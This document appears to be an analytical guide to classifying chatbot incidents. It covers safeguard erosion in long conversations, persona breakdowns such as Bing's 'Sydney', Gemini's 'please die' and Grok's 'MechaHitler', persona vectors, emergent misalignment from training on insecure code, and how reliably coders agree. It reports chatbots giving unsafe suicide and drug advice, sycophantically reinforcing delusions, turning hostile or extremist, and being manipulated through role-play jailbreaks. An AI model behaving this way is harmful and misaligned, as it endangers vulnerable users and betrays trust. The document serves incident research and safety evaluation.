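| | Constant risk | Eroding safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure at each of replies 1–50 | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of failure at each of replies 51–100 | 1% | 2% |
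| At least one failure in replies 1–50 | 39% | 0% |
| At least one failure in replies 51–100 | 39% | 64% |
| At least one failure in the whole conversation | 63% | 64% |

A chatbot whose safeguards weaken and one with a constant risk of failure per reply would both fail more often in long conversations than in short ones. To tell them apart, an investigator has to compare early replies with late ones. A single late failure proves little, because the chatbot with constant risk will also often give dozens of safe replies before its first bad one.

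Several failures are more informative than one. Suppose a user mentions suicide in ten messages, and the chatbot responds safely to the first five and unsafely to the last five. If the five failures were distributed at random among the ten replies, the chance of them all coming last would be 1 in 252. This comparison is fair only if the ten messages are similar. If the user became less explicit over time, the later messages may have been harder to recognise as mentions of suicide.

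Salmani and Lewis measured the share of safe replies at each point in the conversation. A constant, independent risk would have kept that share level, so their results are evidence against this explanation for the models they tested. However, the share would also fall if a model had a constant chance of giving its first unsafe reply and then usually kept giving them. The timing of the first unsafe reply is therefore important, and the researchers recommend that evaluations consider it.

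The same arithmetic applies to companies' reliability claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's claim that an updated model is more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. That would be a good result if it meant that 95% of whole conversations were free of failures, but if the figure referred to single replies, a conversation with 20 difficult moments would have a 64% chance of at least one failure.

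### Other explanations for a late failure

Even if the replies clearly got worse, the decline could have several causes. Early instructions may have less influence in a long conversation. System instructions of 1,000 tokens fill half of a 2,000-token context but only 1% of a 100,000-token one, and models do not use all parts of a long context equally well. The program may also have dropped early messages in which the user disclosed a risk.

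The model may also have adapted to the user. Its earlier replies stay in the context, so one concession makes similar replies more likely later. This overlaps with sycophancy and gradual drift in the chatbot's character, so a transcript may justify more than one code.

Stored memory can carry the effects of one conversation into the next. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory contained Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". Memory can also make a chatbot safer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. In the company's own tests, its updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these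 figures don't show how many failures remain.

OpenAI introduced the summaries because some risks become clear only when the model connects several messages. A request may look harmless unless the model considers what the user wrote the day before. If a safeguard never made such connections, its failure to detect the risk doesn't show that it weakened.

The company may also have replaced the model. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use but later did. Their complaint links the change to the launch of GPT-4o, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). A coder who read only about the change might code the case as erosion.

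| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Is it safeguard erosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Diluted instructions | The reply stays unsafe when neutral text of equal length replaces the earlier conversation, but becomes safe when the program repeats the instructions | Yes |
| Adaptation to the user | The reply becomes safe when neutral text of equal length replaces the earlier conversation | Yes |
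| Stored memory | A new chat fails with the stored notes and succeeds without them | Only if the code covers several conversations |
| Constant risk at every turn | Failures are about as common among early replies as among late ones | No |
| Unconnected warning signs | The reply becomes safe when a note tells the model about the earlier signs | No |
| New model version | The replies change on the release date, and the old version still answers safely | No |

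As with sycophancy, outsiders can seldom run these tests on real conversations. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. An expert with access through the courts might be able to run the tests.

### Recording harm that builds up slowly

The AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as a sudden event. This definition fits a chatbot that insults a customer much better than one whose replies get worse over months. A death is sudden, so the Raine and Carrier cases qualify. The case of someone who slowly stops sleeping, working and seeing friends may never qualify, even if the chatbot failed in the same way. A database with this rule will tend to include safeguard erosion only when it ends in a crisis, which makes the mechanism look rarer and deadlier than it is.

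A single incident date also hides most of the history.

| Stage | Adam Raine | Alice Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest relevant messages, as alleged | By December 2024 | From March 2024 |
| First unsafe reply | Not established | Not established |
| Death | April 2025 | 2 July 2025 |
| Lawsuit | 26 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 |

If a database records only the date of death, a researcher may link the incident to the model running then, although the trouble could have begun under an earlier one. Databases should record start and end dates, and the date of the first known failure if available. They should also keep one record for the whole course of events, because a separate record for each bad reply would count one person's harm many times.

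### What a coder needs from the transcript

A few quoted messages can justify a code for the outcome, but the evidence for erosion lies in the change between replies. A coder should look for:

- the complete messages from both sides, in order and with dates and times;
- the points at which one chat ended and another began;
- similar disclosures or requests from early and late in the conversation, with the chatbot's reply to each;
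- the model version behind each reply, and any changes to the system instructions;
- the stored notes that the program supplied, and any early messages that it dropped or condensed;
- the filters' flags, and what the company did in response;
- any sign that the user deliberately tried to get around a safeguard.

Coders need both early and late replies to identify safeguard erosion. If a complaint or news report quotes a safe early reply and an unsafe later reply to a similar message, and nothing suggests a deliberate attempt to get around the safeguard, the coder can enter "safeguard erosion (potential)". The code should change to "known" only if the full record shows a pattern that chance is unlikely to explain and rules out a new model version or changed instructions. If the source shows only that a conversation was long and ended badly, the coder should enter "unknown" and list erosion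 in the note as a possible mechanism.

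## Persona breakdown and erratic behaviour as a category

Some chatbot incidents make the news because of how the chatbot speaks to its user, as when a search assistant accuses its user of lying or a homework helper tells a student to die. Persona breakdown is the usual label for such behaviour, but it is harder to use as a mechanism code than it seems.

A persona is the character that a chatbot presents. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the default persona, which comes from fine-tuning, as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, one of many characters that a model can play. The operator's system instructions then adjust this default. Researchers use "persona" interchangeably with traits, roles and characters, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026).

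In a persona breakdown, the chatbot departs from the character its operator intended. Typical signs are hostility, declarations of feeling, claims to be someone else and sudden extremism. None of these signs is enough to code an incident as a breakdown unless the coder knows the intended character, because the operator of a companionship app may have instructed its chatbot to declare love.

### Three cases and their stated causes

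Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot in February 2023, and users soon reported strange replies. Newman's *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes one in which Bing accused a user of trying to deceive and annoy it, and added, "I have been a good Bing." GeekWire reported that a conversation with the chatbot unsettled New York Times columnist Kevin Roose so much that he couldn't sleep. The chatbot told him that it was called Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and that it loved him.

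Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* attributed the problems to sessions of 15 or more questions. The company believed that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft published this the night before Roose's column appeared, so it explains a general pattern and can't establish what happened in his conversation.

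In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was asking Google's Gemini about the challenges facing ageing adults. Gemini's reply called him "a burden on society" and ended by asking him to die. Google told CBS News that this was an example of the "non-sensical responses" language models sometimes give (CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). The message was coherent and addressed to its reader, so that description fits it poorly, and it doesn't identify a cause. In a second statement, Google said the incident was apparently isolated and "specific to this conversation", and that it was still investigating (Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*). Some Reddit users suspected that Reddy had manipulated Gemini, which he denied. Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether that was possible.

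Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July 2025. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers complained that it had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Of the three companies, xAI gave the most specific explanation. xAI said an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time, and blamed three lines. These described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human".

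This account has some outside support. Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed a shift to the right, which Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI traced to a change in the system instructions. That doesn't show that the change was accidental or that the instructions were the only cause. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, first complained that Grok had been too compliant with users. He later wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system instructions, but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model (Maginative, 2025). The explanations are compatible, since a bad instruction can bring out something the model learned in training.

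Days later, the newer Grok 4 gave its surname as MechaHitler. According to a statement from xAI quoted by Willison (2025), the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found the meme about the earlier incident. This was a source-grounding failure, although a screenshot of the answer would look like a repeat of that incident.

| Case | Visible behaviour | Developer's stated cause | Best mechanism code |
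|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Hostility, declarations of love, another name | Confusion in long sessions; reflecting the user's tone | Persona breakdown (potential), if the transcript shows the change |
| Gemini, November 2024 | Hostility | None, beyond "non-sensical responses" | Unknown |
| Grok, 8 July 2025 | Extremism, another name | Outdated instructions added by an update | Changed system instruction |
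| Grok 4, days later | Another name | A web search that found a meme | Source-grounding failure |

Microsoft could restart the conversation and xAI could delete three lines of Grok's instructions, but neither fix would have solved the other company's problem. For these incidents, "persona breakdown" describes only a symptom. It is even debatable whether Grok left its persona. It departed from the one xAI claims to have intended, but it may have followed its actual instructions quite closely.

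### RealHarm's "unsettling interaction"

RealHarm (Le Jeune et al.) has the nearest match for persona breakdown, a category called unsettling interaction. It defines these interactions by the "unease, discomfort, or psychological distress" they cause the user. Its examples include a chatbot that expresses undue frustration and one that becomes dramatic or introspective. The Bing and Gemini incidents fit this category well.

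The category fits Grok less well, because its public posts harmed people outside the conversation. RealHarm's tags for toxicity and discrimination describe those posts better. The definition also refers to "expected professional conduct", which is hard to apply to a companion or a fictional character. The definition leaves out users who enjoy the change, such as a person who is delighted by a chatbot's claim to be conscious and stops seeking advice elsewhere.

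This category overlaps considerably with neighbouring tags. A sarcastic reply can also count as brand-damaging conduct, a bullying one as toxicity and a profane one as operational disruption. The overlap does little harm in a single record, but a count of unsettling interactions will depend on how readily coders add a second tag. That count does not measure how often persona breakdown was the only cause.

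### Measuring a model's character

A persona breakdown could be a mechanism if models have an internal state that corresponds to being in character and leaving that state produces the bad replies. Researchers have found partial evidence for both conditions.

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in those numbers that correspond to character traits. To find one for "evil", researchers prompt the model to answer questions once as an evil character and once as a harmless one. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The vector is the average activation over the evil answers minus the average over the harmless ones.

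Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 2 in evil answers and 1 and 2 in harmless ones. The vector would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0). Adding a multiple of it while the model writes should make the answers more evil, and subtracting it should make them less so. Engineers can also measure how far an answer's activations lie in that direction, which would let them monitor a chatbot in use.

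Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four such vectors at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Vectors they extracted after 0.22% of pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning, still changed the finished chatbot's behaviour. Fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken unpleasant characters without removing them, which makes it less surprising that they sometimes reappear.

A persona vector doesn't isolate persona breakdown from other mechanisms. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two open models and found that hallucination and sycophancy were among the traits that steering increased most. A coder who treated every shift along a persona vector as a breakdown would code hallucination and sycophancy as breakdowns too. The method also works unevenly, because one of the two models refused to write "evil" examples and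 the researchers had to use a vector from a fine-tuned version of it.

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model has moved from its default character, which is closer to the coder's question. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and jester, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the models' normal answers and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

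They then had each model hold 100 conversations with a simulated user on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the default during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. The wording of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. This fits Microsoft's point about tone better than its point about length.

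A persona can be far from the default Assistant without being harmful. In another test, distance correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and an angel was about as far from the Assistant as a demon. The best evidence that drift contributes to harm comes from replays of several troubling conversations, in which the researchers kept the user messages the same but prevented the activations from falling below a normal value on the axis. In one of the original conversations, Qwen told a user with worried relatives, "You're not losing touch with reality." In the replay, it no longer reinforced the delusion. Lu and colleagues also describe the original replies as sycophantic, so even this experiment doesn't separate drift from sycophancy.

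None of this has been shown for Bing, Gemini or Grok. The models tested had 27 to 70 billion parameters, none was a leading commercial system, and the users were simulated. The findings fit Roose's conversation, in which he pressed the chatbot about its "shadow self", but fit Reddy's poorly, because practical requests like homework questions kept the models in character.

### When narrow training changes the whole character

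A developer can also change a model's character by accident during fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The often-quoted 20% rate of such answers comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

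*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also reports emergent misalignment in models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on the car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The team compared the model's activations before and after training and found a feature that was active in all the misaligned models, which they named "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

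The size of the effect varies widely. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. That threshold may hold only for insecure code, since *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports misaligned answers more than 40% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on wrong advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the rates of misaligned answers after medical, financial and sports training were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models across thirteen training datasets and finds that models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

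These experiments show that bad training data can cause a broad change of character, but they are weak evidence that it has caused any public incident. Most used synthetic answers written to be wrong. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that documents written by people did not reliably produce the effect, whereas synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did. A coder should consider this cause when a newly fine-tuned model misbehaves in fresh conversations on subjects unrelated to its fine-tuning, and the previous version does not. The coder should then record the training data as the cause, since that is what the developer has to fix.

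### When to use the code

Persona breakdown should be a mechanism code only if the evidence suggests that an ordinary conversation drew the model out of its intended character. A transcript is enough for "persona breakdown (potential)" if the replies move away from that character step by step and no instruction or retrieved page explains the change. Roose's published transcript meets this standard. A "known" code would require the developer to confirm the drift with internal measurements or replays of that conversation.

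In other cases, the label belongs in the outcome field as a description. If the record identifies an earlier cause, such as xAI's instructions, that cause is the mechanism. If the record contains only an erratic reply, or a sudden one like Gemini's that nothing earlier in the record explains, the mechanism is "unknown" and the note lists persona breakdown as one candidate. If the reply is alarming mainly because it endorses what the user believes, sycophancy is the better candidate.

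A character that the user asked for is not a breakdown, even if it is unpleasant. A chatbot that plays a rude pirate on request, for example, is following instructions. If the user requested the role to get around a safeguard, the incident is coded as a jailbreak. In Lu and colleagues' tests, such roles raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5–4.5% to 65–89%.

Once a user requests a character, that character becomes the standard for judging the chatbot's later behaviour. A chatbot that agrees to play a patient tutor and then insults the student has broken character, and so has one that keeps claiming to be a pirate after the user asks it to stop. For the ChatGPT "boyfriend" in Incident 1383, a sudden threat would count as a breakdown, but expressions of affection would not.

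## Incidents with several mechanisms, thin evidence, and what the counts show

A record can contain evidence of several mechanisms, or too little evidence of any. Coding schemes differ in how they handle these cases, and the choice affects both the individual record and the totals.

### One brief under two schemes

The brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, which cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, can fall into different categories. In their preprint, Li and colleagues code court filings of this kind as both hallucination and improper use, because they record every failure mode that applies. They recommend looking for combinations because, if harm depends on two failures, preventing either one may be enough to avoid it.

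Bajaj's paper of August 2026 sorts failures that ordinary monitoring doesn't detect into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operational failures. Each class corresponds to a part of the system or the organisation, so that the team responsible for that part can fix the failure. Bajaj puts *Mata* under safety and compliance. On this view, inventing citations is normal behaviour for a model, and the failure was the missing check between ChatGPT's answer and the court.

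Both classifications refer to the fact that nobody looked up the cases before filing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lawyers, and Bajaj to the design of the system. A bar association planning a training course would probably prefer the code for improper use, while a legal software company would learn more from the code for the missing check.

Two other examples in Bajaj's paper differ from the codes recommended so far:

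| Incident | Bajaj's class | Recommended mechanism code |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer files invented cases | Safety and compliance | Hallucination, with improper use |
| A model gives outdated regulatory information from a stale document index | Integration | Source-grounding failure |
| Bing's chatbot becomes "Sydney" | Integration (prompt injection or jailbreak) | Persona breakdown (potential), or jailbreak if the user deliberately caused it |

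Bajaj's rule is not entirely consistent. The stale index is classed under integration because the fault lies there, even though outdated regulatory information can easily cause legal trouble. For hallucinated legal citations, however, Bajaj reports that the mechanism suggested model drift, the consequence suggested safety and compliance, and both coders "labeled by consequence". Model drift is also a poor fit for *Mata*, because Bajaj defines it as a change in a model's output and nothing suggests that ChatGPT had changed when it invented the cases. The scheme therefore has no class for ordinary hallucination. It can help a company assign repairs, but it can't be used to measure how often models invent things.

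### Recording several causes

A codebook can tell coders to record all the causes that apply, only the cause nearest to the harm, or an ordered chain of causes. In an invented case, a saver asks her bank's chatbot, "There's no charge for closing my account early, is there?" It replies, "That's right, there's no charge." An employee then closes the account without giving a warning the bank's rules require, and the saver loses £900 in interest.

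Coders who record every mechanism that applies will list both possible sycophancy and the employee's omission. If they record only the nearest cause, they will list just the omission, and counts of mechanisms will miss the chatbot's error. An ordered chain keeps both failures and shows that the chatbot's came first.

The rule strongly affects how many codes a record receives. Li and colleagues, whose coders looked for the most proximate issue, assigned an average of 1.12 modes per incident. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, which introduced Goals, Methods, and Failures, Pittaras and McGregor report an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident for their first 41 incidents. The incidents were different, but the instructions probably explain much of the gap, because Pittaras and McGregor also asked for causes that were merely likely. When coders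 record more causes per incident, each cause tends to appear in a larger share of incidents, even if the incidents are the same.

Chains are particularly useful when an early fault changes the meaning of a later one. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) analysed 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent. For each incident, Wu identified a trigger that started the problem, an amplifier that spread it, and a concealer, which is a protection whose absence kept people from noticing. In one incident, a logging bug cached an error page from a web request. A language model read the error text and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent the analysis to the user.

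Under Wu's definitions, the error response would be the trigger, the logging bug the amplifier, and the lack of a check on the text the concealer. A coder who saw only the analysis would call it hallucination. Source-grounding failure is the better code given the whole chain, because the model based its story on bad material the system had supplied. The chain also includes Bajaj's missing check, which explains why nobody caught an error but not how it arose.

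Wu was the system's operator and had its logs. News reports rarely contain that much detail, so most coders need a procedure that also works with an incomplete chain:

1. Record the outcome, then list every failure for which the record contains a supporting passage.
2. Copy the passage next to each failure and add a certainty label.
3. Number the failures in order if the record shows the order. Otherwise, leave them unnumbered.
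4. Put missing checks, excessive permissions and similar conditions in a field for contributing factors.
5. If a study needs exactly one code per incident, choose it by a rule written in advance and keep the full list.

For a study of chatbot mechanisms, the best single code is usually the earliest failure in the AI system. The most immediate cause is often that a person didn't check something, so coding that cause would give very different chatbot errors the same code.

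### Applying the certainty labels

In Pittaras and McGregor's scheme, "known" means that the annotator is nearly certain that a code applies, and "potential" means that the annotator has above-average certainty. Annotators store the supporting passage and explain in a comment why the code and the label fit. Annotating an incident took about 3 to 5 minutes once the necessary categories existed, compared with 20 to 30 minutes when annotators also had to create categories.

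In the pilot, 51% of the labels for systems' goals, methods and causes of failure were "potential". The goals are nearly always known. If every goal label was "known", only about 39% of the labels for methods and causes were "known".

The saver's record might look like this after a newspaper published the exchange:

| Order | Failure | Certainty | Supporting passage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
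| 1 | Sycophancy | Potential | "There's no charge … is there?" and "That's right" | She suggested the answer, but the chatbot might have given it anyway |
| 2 | Employee omitted a required warning | Known | The bank admits that he "did not give the required warning" | The admission is against the bank's interest |

If the newspaper had reported only that the chatbot gave wrong advice, the first entry would be "unknown", with hallucination, source-grounding failure and sycophancy as candidates. The second would still be "known". Each failure in a record therefore needs its own certainty label.

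One part of the published workflow could distort the counts. To help choose likely causes, Pittaras and McGregor's annotators look up the codes on earlier incidents with similar goals and technologies. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but if the first ten false court citations in a database have a hallucination code, a coder will be inclined to give it to the eleventh, even if a search tool copied that citation from someone else's brief. Coders can list candidates from earlier incidents in the note, but they should assign a code only on evidence from the incident itself.

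Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between coders as a sign that an incident is opaque or hard to diagnose. If two coders disagree after reading the same passage, the code should normally be "potential" or "unknown", even if one eventually persuades the other.

Published totals should keep the labels separate. Suppose a database has 200 records, with hallucination coded as known in 30 and potential in 50. Another 20 have an unknown mechanism, with hallucination as a candidate. Hallucination's share is 15% if only the known cases count, 40% with the potential ones added, and at most 50% with the candidates as well. A single figure of 40% would not show that 50 of the 80 records behind it rest on suggestive evidence.

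### Why the published shares differ

Li and colleagues attributed 56 of their 499 incidents (about 11%) to hallucination and 198 (about 40%) to malicious use. In the RealHarm collection, Le Jeune and colleagues found misinformation in more than a third of cases and attributed 15% to intentional abuse. The studies had different rules for including incidents, so these figures don't necessarily conflict.

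| | Li and colleagues | Le Jeune and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 499 incidents | 68 unsafe conversations |
| Deepfakes and other images, audio and video | Included | Excluded |
| Published text of the conversation | Not required | Required |
| Who had to be at risk of harm | Anyone | The deployer |
| False statements | Hallucination, 11% | Misinformation and Fabrication, more than a third |
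| Deliberate misuse | Malicious use, 40% | Intentional abuse, 15% |

The choice of denominator makes little difference here. Hallucination falls to 10% and malicious use to 36% when they are calculated as shares of the 557 codes across Li and colleagues' 14 modes.

Excluding deepfakes matters much more. Counting only the 219 incidents with text output could raise the share of hallucinations from 11% to at most 26%, if all 56 hallucinations were among them.

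The rule about harm to the deployer probably explains some of the remaining gap. Li and colleagues found that hallucination was the mode most often associated with harm to users and to the companies that developed or deployed the systems, while malicious use and undisclosed or unwelcome use were most often associated with harm to everyone else. A collection limited to harm to deployers will therefore tend to contain more hallucinations, even if it draws on the same databases. Requiring a published conversation probably has a similar effect, because someone who receives an absurd answer can post a screenshot, while a criminal has good reason to keep his prompts private.

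The definitions also differ. The category Misinformation and Fabrication covers partial information that causes confusion, and Le Jeune and colleagues also apply it to Tay's denial of the Holocaust. Li and colleagues might code Tay under adversarial prompting alone if they considered user manipulation the most proximate cause.

The 40% and 15% figures for deliberate misuse measure mostly separate things because their definitions differ so much. The 40% is for malicious use, which is aimed at other people. The 15% is for intentional abuse in RealHarm, and Le Jeune and colleagues' main example of it is prompt injection, in which a user attacks the chatbot itself. The closest mode in Li and colleagues' list is lack of robustness against adversarial prompting, with 19 incidents, which is 4% of all their incidents and at most 9% of those involving text. On this closer comparison, RealHarm has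 the higher share of abuse.

Small numbers add further uncertainty. Le Jeune and colleagues' percentages for causes are consistent with counts of 52, 10 and 6 out of 68 conversations, so the 15% for abuse probably represents ten conversations. Adding two more abuse conversations to the dataset would have raised it to about 17%. They warn against treating the dataset as a quantitative benchmark.

An older study shows a similar contrast. According to Li and colleagues, Velázquez and colleagues (2024) analysed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harms were not malicious and affected the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to generative AI. This is plausible, especially since a separate study of speech generators found that most harms fell on people who had not used the system. But Velázquez and colleagues used language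 models to classify the incidents, so some of the difference may come from the coding.

### How well coders agree

Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, given how often each uses each category. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, calculated kappa for a ledger of failures by AI agents that edited one person's files. The category was the same in both coding passes for 72.6% of the failures, compared with about 22% expected by chance. Kappa was therefore 0.65, meaning that agreement achieved roughly 65% of the possible improvement over chance.

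| Study | What the coders classified | Categories | Items | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi | Type of agent failure | 10 | 117 | 0.65 |
| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi | Type of fix | 6 | 117 | 0.89 |
| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi | Whether the failure recurred | 3 | 30 | 0.56 |
| Bajaj | Class of production failure | 6 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Cemri and colleagues, as cited by Wu | Failures of systems with several agents | 14 | Not stated by Wu | 0.88 |

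The 0.65 figure may be too optimistic for news reports, because both coders in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study were language models, and the second classified summaries written by the first. If a summary left out an important fact, both models could choose the same wrong category. The disagreements are still useful for anyone writing a codebook, because 18 of the 32 disagreements about category involved "other". This vague leftover category caused more disagreements than any boundary between two specific failures.

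In the ledger, the two coding passes disagreed about recurrence only when one marked "unknown" and the other cited concrete evidence. They agreed in all 11 cases where both gave a definite answer. A codebook should therefore specify how much evidence is enough for a definite answer, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did by requiring seven days without a repeat before a failure could count as not having recurred.

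Bajaj's perfect agreement score is limited evidence of reliable coding, because the two coders compared only 20 incidents. Coders who normally agree on 86% of incidents would still agree on all 20 about one time in 20. The paper also discloses a connection between the coders, who were Bajaj and an engineer who had written one of the papers Bajaj cites. Their agreement doesn't show that their rules were sound, since both classified hallucinated citations by their consequence, which is questionable.

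Having fewer categories often makes agreement easier, but so can having more detailed evidence. Cemri and colleagues reached agreement of 0.88 with 14 categories, using detailed logs of the agents' actions. Coders can also usually read the type of fix in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger directly from the records. Choosing between sycophancy and hallucination from three quoted sentences is much harder, and none of these figures measures agreement on that choice.

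### Conclusions the counts can support

A count can show that a mechanism occurs and describe what a particular collection contains. Large differences within a collection are also fairly robust to coding errors. In Li and colleagues' dataset, malicious use would remain the most common mode unless at least 57 of its incidents belonged under problematic data collection and use, which ranks second with 86. Small differences are much less reliable. Improper use has 23 incidents and adversarial prompting has 19, so moving three from improper use to adversarial prompting would reverse their order.

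However, agreement between coders can't correct for incidents missing from the collection. Li and colleagues expect deepfakes to be overreported because they are sensational and easy to understand. Failures in data collection or safeguards may be underreported because companies have little reason to publish them, and employees may conceal unauthorised use of AI at work. These counts therefore can't show that malicious use causes 40% of all harm from generative AI, or that hallucination causes 11%.

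How hard people look for failures can greatly change a mechanism's share of the count. Stale documentation accounts for 48 of the 118 failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger, or 41%, but 35 of the 48 came to light on one day, when the author ran two full audits. Without those 35, it would account for 13 of 83, or 16%. Atherton's search for Kosovan incidents had a similar effect on the AI Incident Database. A rise in a mechanism's count therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism has become more common.

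Counts are even less informative about failures that people don't notice. Bajaj classifies 19 of 36 documented incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert went off and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. All of Wu's incidents had a silent phase because Wu selected them for it. Neither study can estimate how many failures stay hidden, because an incident enters a collection only after someone notices it. For the same reason, a low count for sycophancy or safeguard erosion doesn't show that the mechanism is rare.

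Incident counts also can't provide a failure rate, because they don't include the conversations that went well. If one chatbot has 40 recorded hallucinations and another has 10, the first may simply have more users or attract more journalists. To compare them, an investigator would need to take random samples of conversations from both products, including ones nobody complained about, and code them by the same rules.

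## How errors in open-ended text differ from classification errors

Calculating a failure rate requires a rule for deciding which outputs are failures. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, and the output is a failure if that label doesn't match the correct one. A chatbot's answer is free text, and often there is no correct answer to compare it with.

### The classifier's error model

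A spam filter labels every email "spam" or "not spam", and a person who reads the email can usually say which label is right. The filter can make only two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate email that it blocks, and a false negative is a spam email that it lets through. Suppose an engineer tests a filter on 1,000 emails, 100 of them spam, and repeats the test a year later with 1,000 new emails in the same proportions:

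| | First test | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 90 | 60 |
| Spam let through (false negatives) | 10 | 40 |
| Legitimate emails delivered | 882 | 873 |
| Legitimate emails blocked (false positives) | 18 | 27 |
| Accuracy (share of correct labels) | 97.2% | 93.3% |

Spammers changed their wording during the year while the filter stayed the same, so the new emails looked less like the ones it had learned from. Engineers call this distribution shift. They also report missed spam and wrongly blocked emails separately, because a filter that blocked nothing would still be 90% accurate on these emails.

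These calculations assume that every email has one correct label, that someone can find out what it is, and that the filter can judge each email separately. They also assume that the task is narrow enough for engineers to notice when the inputs have changed. These assumptions sometimes fail for real classifiers, since people disagree about whether some newsletters are spam, but they fail far more often for chatbots.

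### Many acceptable answers

If a user asks for a toast for her sister's wedding, thousands of different texts would do. A grader therefore has to check the answer against a list of requirements rather than a single stored answer, and the answer may meet only some of them. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) graded 22 model configurations this way on 209 long tasks in Chinese. The best, GPT-5.5, earned 77% of the available credit on average but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its answers, and either figure could reasonably be called its accuracy.

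Sometimes nobody has written the requirements down. The sister may want a funny toast and get a solemn one that is well written and has no mistakes. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call this a "silent mismatch". The chatbot's answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody mentions the difference. Potts and Sudhof found that silent mismatches are closely associated with creative writing. A coder can't identify one from a transcript that gives no sign of what the user wanted.

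### Failures without a false statement

In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) could judge chatbots against the system instructions that university teachers had written for them, which is an unusually good standard. They analysed 900 conversations between 35 of these chatbots and their intended users, who were all adults and mostly students. One conversation could contain several failures.

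| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step that the teacher's instructions required | 53.8% |
| Did not explain its role or what the user could expect | 33.4% |
| Gave too much information for the learner or the task | 27.1% |
| Asked several questions at once and left some unanswered | 21.1% |
| Broke an explicit restriction | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Gave the answer too early | 8.6% |
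| Kept guiding a student who needed a direct answer | 5.7% |

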